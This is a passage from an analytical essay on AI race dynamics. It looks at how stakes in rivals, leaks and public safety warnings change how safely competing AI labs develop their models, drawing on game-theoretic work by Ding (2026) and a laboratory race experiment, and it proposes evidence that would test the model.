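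Companies that own part of a rival should have lower enmity (e), but the effect may be small. If Google would otherwise have an e of 1, meaning it would lose everything if Anthropic won, its 13.4% stake would reduce e to about 0.87. With a lead of 0.2, Anthropic could then hold a safety level of 0.23, up only slightly from 0.20. The same calculation for Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI gives a safety level of 0.27. If Google were ahead, its stake would not help, because the leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity. Revenue from selling a rival's models would lower e further, while a wish for independence, such as Microsoft's, could raise it.

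### What regulators and the public learn

The original theoretical model includes only the competing teams, but a leak about a dangerous AI model also reaches regulators, customers and people who can fix vulnerable software. If the leak leads a regulator to demand better safeguards, it could make the launch safer even though rivals speed up.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that finds proof that its model is dangerous and can warn the public. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. Laboratories with the most valuable lead have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of other laboratories with such a finding. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings,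 yet the overall risk of an accident falls slightly.

Adding a confidential channel to defenders reduces that 61% to about 8% and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large. This supports confidential reports to authorities, such as those California and the EU require, provided the authorities act on them.

A leak, which Ding does not model, resembles compulsory publication because the laboratory can't choose to stay silent. The rival then has more reason to think that the laboratory is ahead, and in the same example the rival always speeds up. The laboratory has also had no chance to weigh the benefit to defenders against the harm from a faster race. Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk on average if a laboratory's only reward for giving them is preventing a shared accident, but a leak might not reduce it.

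Ding's main real-world example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about Claude Mythos. OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cyber defenders soon after, but Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule.

### What would count for or against the model

People in a laboratory game behaved partly as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which replays the game with language models, describes the rules. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's chance of losing everything at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average.

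In the experiment, players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. In the two-team model, the follower also chooses a lower safety level than the leader. But players who chose the unsafe option in the experiment endangered only themselves, and the finding comes from exploratory analyses, which researchers usually treat as tentative until retested. Volunteers in a short game may also behave differently from executives who have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

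Testing the model on real companies would require a record of the safety review a company had planned before it got news about a rival. Evidence for the model would be that the company then ran fewer tests or accepted weaker safeguards, and did so more when the news showed a narrow gap than a wide one. Unchanged reviews would count against it, as would cuts that were just as large when the rival was far away. Equally large cuts would suggest a general fear of competition, which doesn't depend on D.

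An earlier launch alone would not be enough to support the theoretical model, because a company can also speed up by adding chips or staff. In 2025, testers blamed rivals for shorter reviews at OpenAI, which offers some support for the model. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in 2026 despite close competition is some evidence against it. Outsiders don't know how large OpenAI believed the gap to be in either case.

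False reports would be a particularly good test of whether news about a rival itself leads a company to cut safety tests. After an accurate report, the company may instead be responding to the rival's product, to the loss of customers, or to a technical advance both companies have made. If it cuts its tests after a false report but before a correction, the rival's real progress can't be the explanation.
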